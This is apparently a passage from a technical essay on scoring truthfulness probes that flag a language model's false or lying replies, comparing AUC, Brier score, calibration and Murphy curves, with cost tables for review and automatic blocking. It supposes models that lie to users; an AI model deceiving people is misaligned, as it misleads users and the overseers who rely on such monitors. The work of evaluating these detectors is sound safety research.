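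Miscalibration can worsen a probe's Brier score without changing its AUC. Suppose a probe gives one probability of being false to half the statements, 80% of which are false, and a lower probability to the other half, 20% of which are false. Its AUC is 0.8 whatever the two probabilities are, but its Brier score is best when they are 0.8 and 0.2.

| Stated probabilities | AUC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Brier score | Miscalibration |
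|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.196 | 0.036 |
| 0.40 and 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.251 | 0.091 |

Accuracy detects the shifted probabilities in the third row but not the overconfident ones in the second. Overconfidence can still be harmful. If a missed falsehood is as bad as 50 false alarms, $\theta$ is about 0.02, and a user who trusts the stated 0.01 will pass the whole lower group. Since 20% of that group is false, passing a statement is as bad as 10 false alarms on average, whereas flagging it would be as bad as 0.8.

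The last column comes from a decomposition used by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*:

$$\text{BS} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is how much the score improves after refitting the probabilities with the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate, and it is 0.25 here. Discrimination is how much the refit probabilities improve on that score, and it is 0.09 in all three rows. In the third row, miscalibration slightly exceeds discrimination, so the probe's probabilities score worse than a constant 0.5, although its ranking is useful.

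Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend showing three graphs together as a "triptych". A reliability diagram compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, and a ROC curve shows discrimination. The third, a Murphy curve, plots average loss against the threshold $\theta$ for a user who flags every statement with a stated probability above $\theta$. Its height at $\theta = 0.5$ is the error rate, and the area under it is the Brier score. If one probe's Murphy curve is everywhere lower than another's, that probe is better for every user who follows this rule, whatever the costs of error.

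They applied the graphs to forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had the weakest discrimination of the four they compared, but a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 versus 0.193). The Dublin forecasts overstated the chance of a flare, which probably explains the difference.

The Brier score also assumes particular costs of error, because it treats every $\theta$ as equally likely. It depends on the base rate as well. If 1% of statements are false, a probe that gives every statement a 0.01 probability of being false scores 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the probe doesn't distinguish any statement from another.

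A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better ranking either. In a simulation by Vashistha and Farahi, the calibrated classifier had the better Brier score and accuracy, but the other classifier ranked cases better. They prove that a classifier that ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities reaches the highest possible utility at any error costs, if the user picks the right threshold. This supports recalibrating a classifier that ranks well instead of discarding it. But the theorem assumes a perfect ordering, and a higher AUC doesn't show that a probe has one. C has a higher AUC than A, but its errors still have a higher total cost when both kinds of error are equally costly.

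The choice of training metric would matter less with unlimited data and a fully flexible classifier. A common way to train for AUC is to minimize an exponential loss over pairs of cases. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (Gao and Zhou, 2012) proves that, with unlimited data and such a classifier, this method also leads to the best accuracy once a proper threshold is chosen. The proof does not cover a linear probe trained on a few thousand statements.

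### Three uses of a truthfulness probe

When researchers use a probe to test whether a model encodes truth, nobody acts on the scores, so there are no error costs to consider. AUC can then mean the chance that a false statement outscores a true one, and Flach and colleagues point out that Hand's objection doesn't apply to that interpretation. It does apply if a researcher then claims that decisions based on the probe with the higher AUC would have lower error costs.

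When a probe ranks replies for human review and reviewers have time to read a fixed number of them, the threshold depends on the other replies, and different probes can reasonably have different thresholds. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept AUC as coherent in this case. The relative costs of the two errors also don't affect the comparison between probes, because each extra lie among the flagged replies means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm.

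The choice between A and C depends on how many replies the reviewers can read. If they can read two of the ten statements, they would find two false ones using C and one using A. If they can read five, they would find three using C and four using A. AUC gives equal weight to every possible number of replies read, so a developer who expects to review between 1% and 5% of replies should instead average recall over that range.

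**Blocking replies automatically.** Hand's objection matters most here, because whether to block a reply should depend on the probability that it is a lie and on the costs of the two errors. Suppose 1% of replies are lies and a probe has an AUC of 0.92 in the normal model. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 replies, counting each wrongly blocked reply as a cost of 1.

| Threshold | A missed lie costs 20 | A missed lie costs 2 |
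|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 200 | 20 |
| Midway between the classes | 189 | 160 |
| 1% false positives | 135 | 22 |
| Cheapest for these costs | 120 | 18 |

The threshold with 1% false positives reduces the cost of errors by about a third in the first column, but in the second column the cost is higher than with no probe. The AUC is the same throughout.

A developer who blocks replies according to a probe's stated probabilities also needs those probabilities to be calibrated at the base rate in use. If missing a lie is 20 times as bad as blocking a true reply, the developer should block replies whose actual probability of being a lie is above 1/21, or about 0.05. But if the probe was calibrated on half-false data and only 1% of replies in use are lies, a stated probability of 0.5 corresponds to an actual probability of 0.01. The developer should then block replies only when the stated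 probability is above about 0.83.
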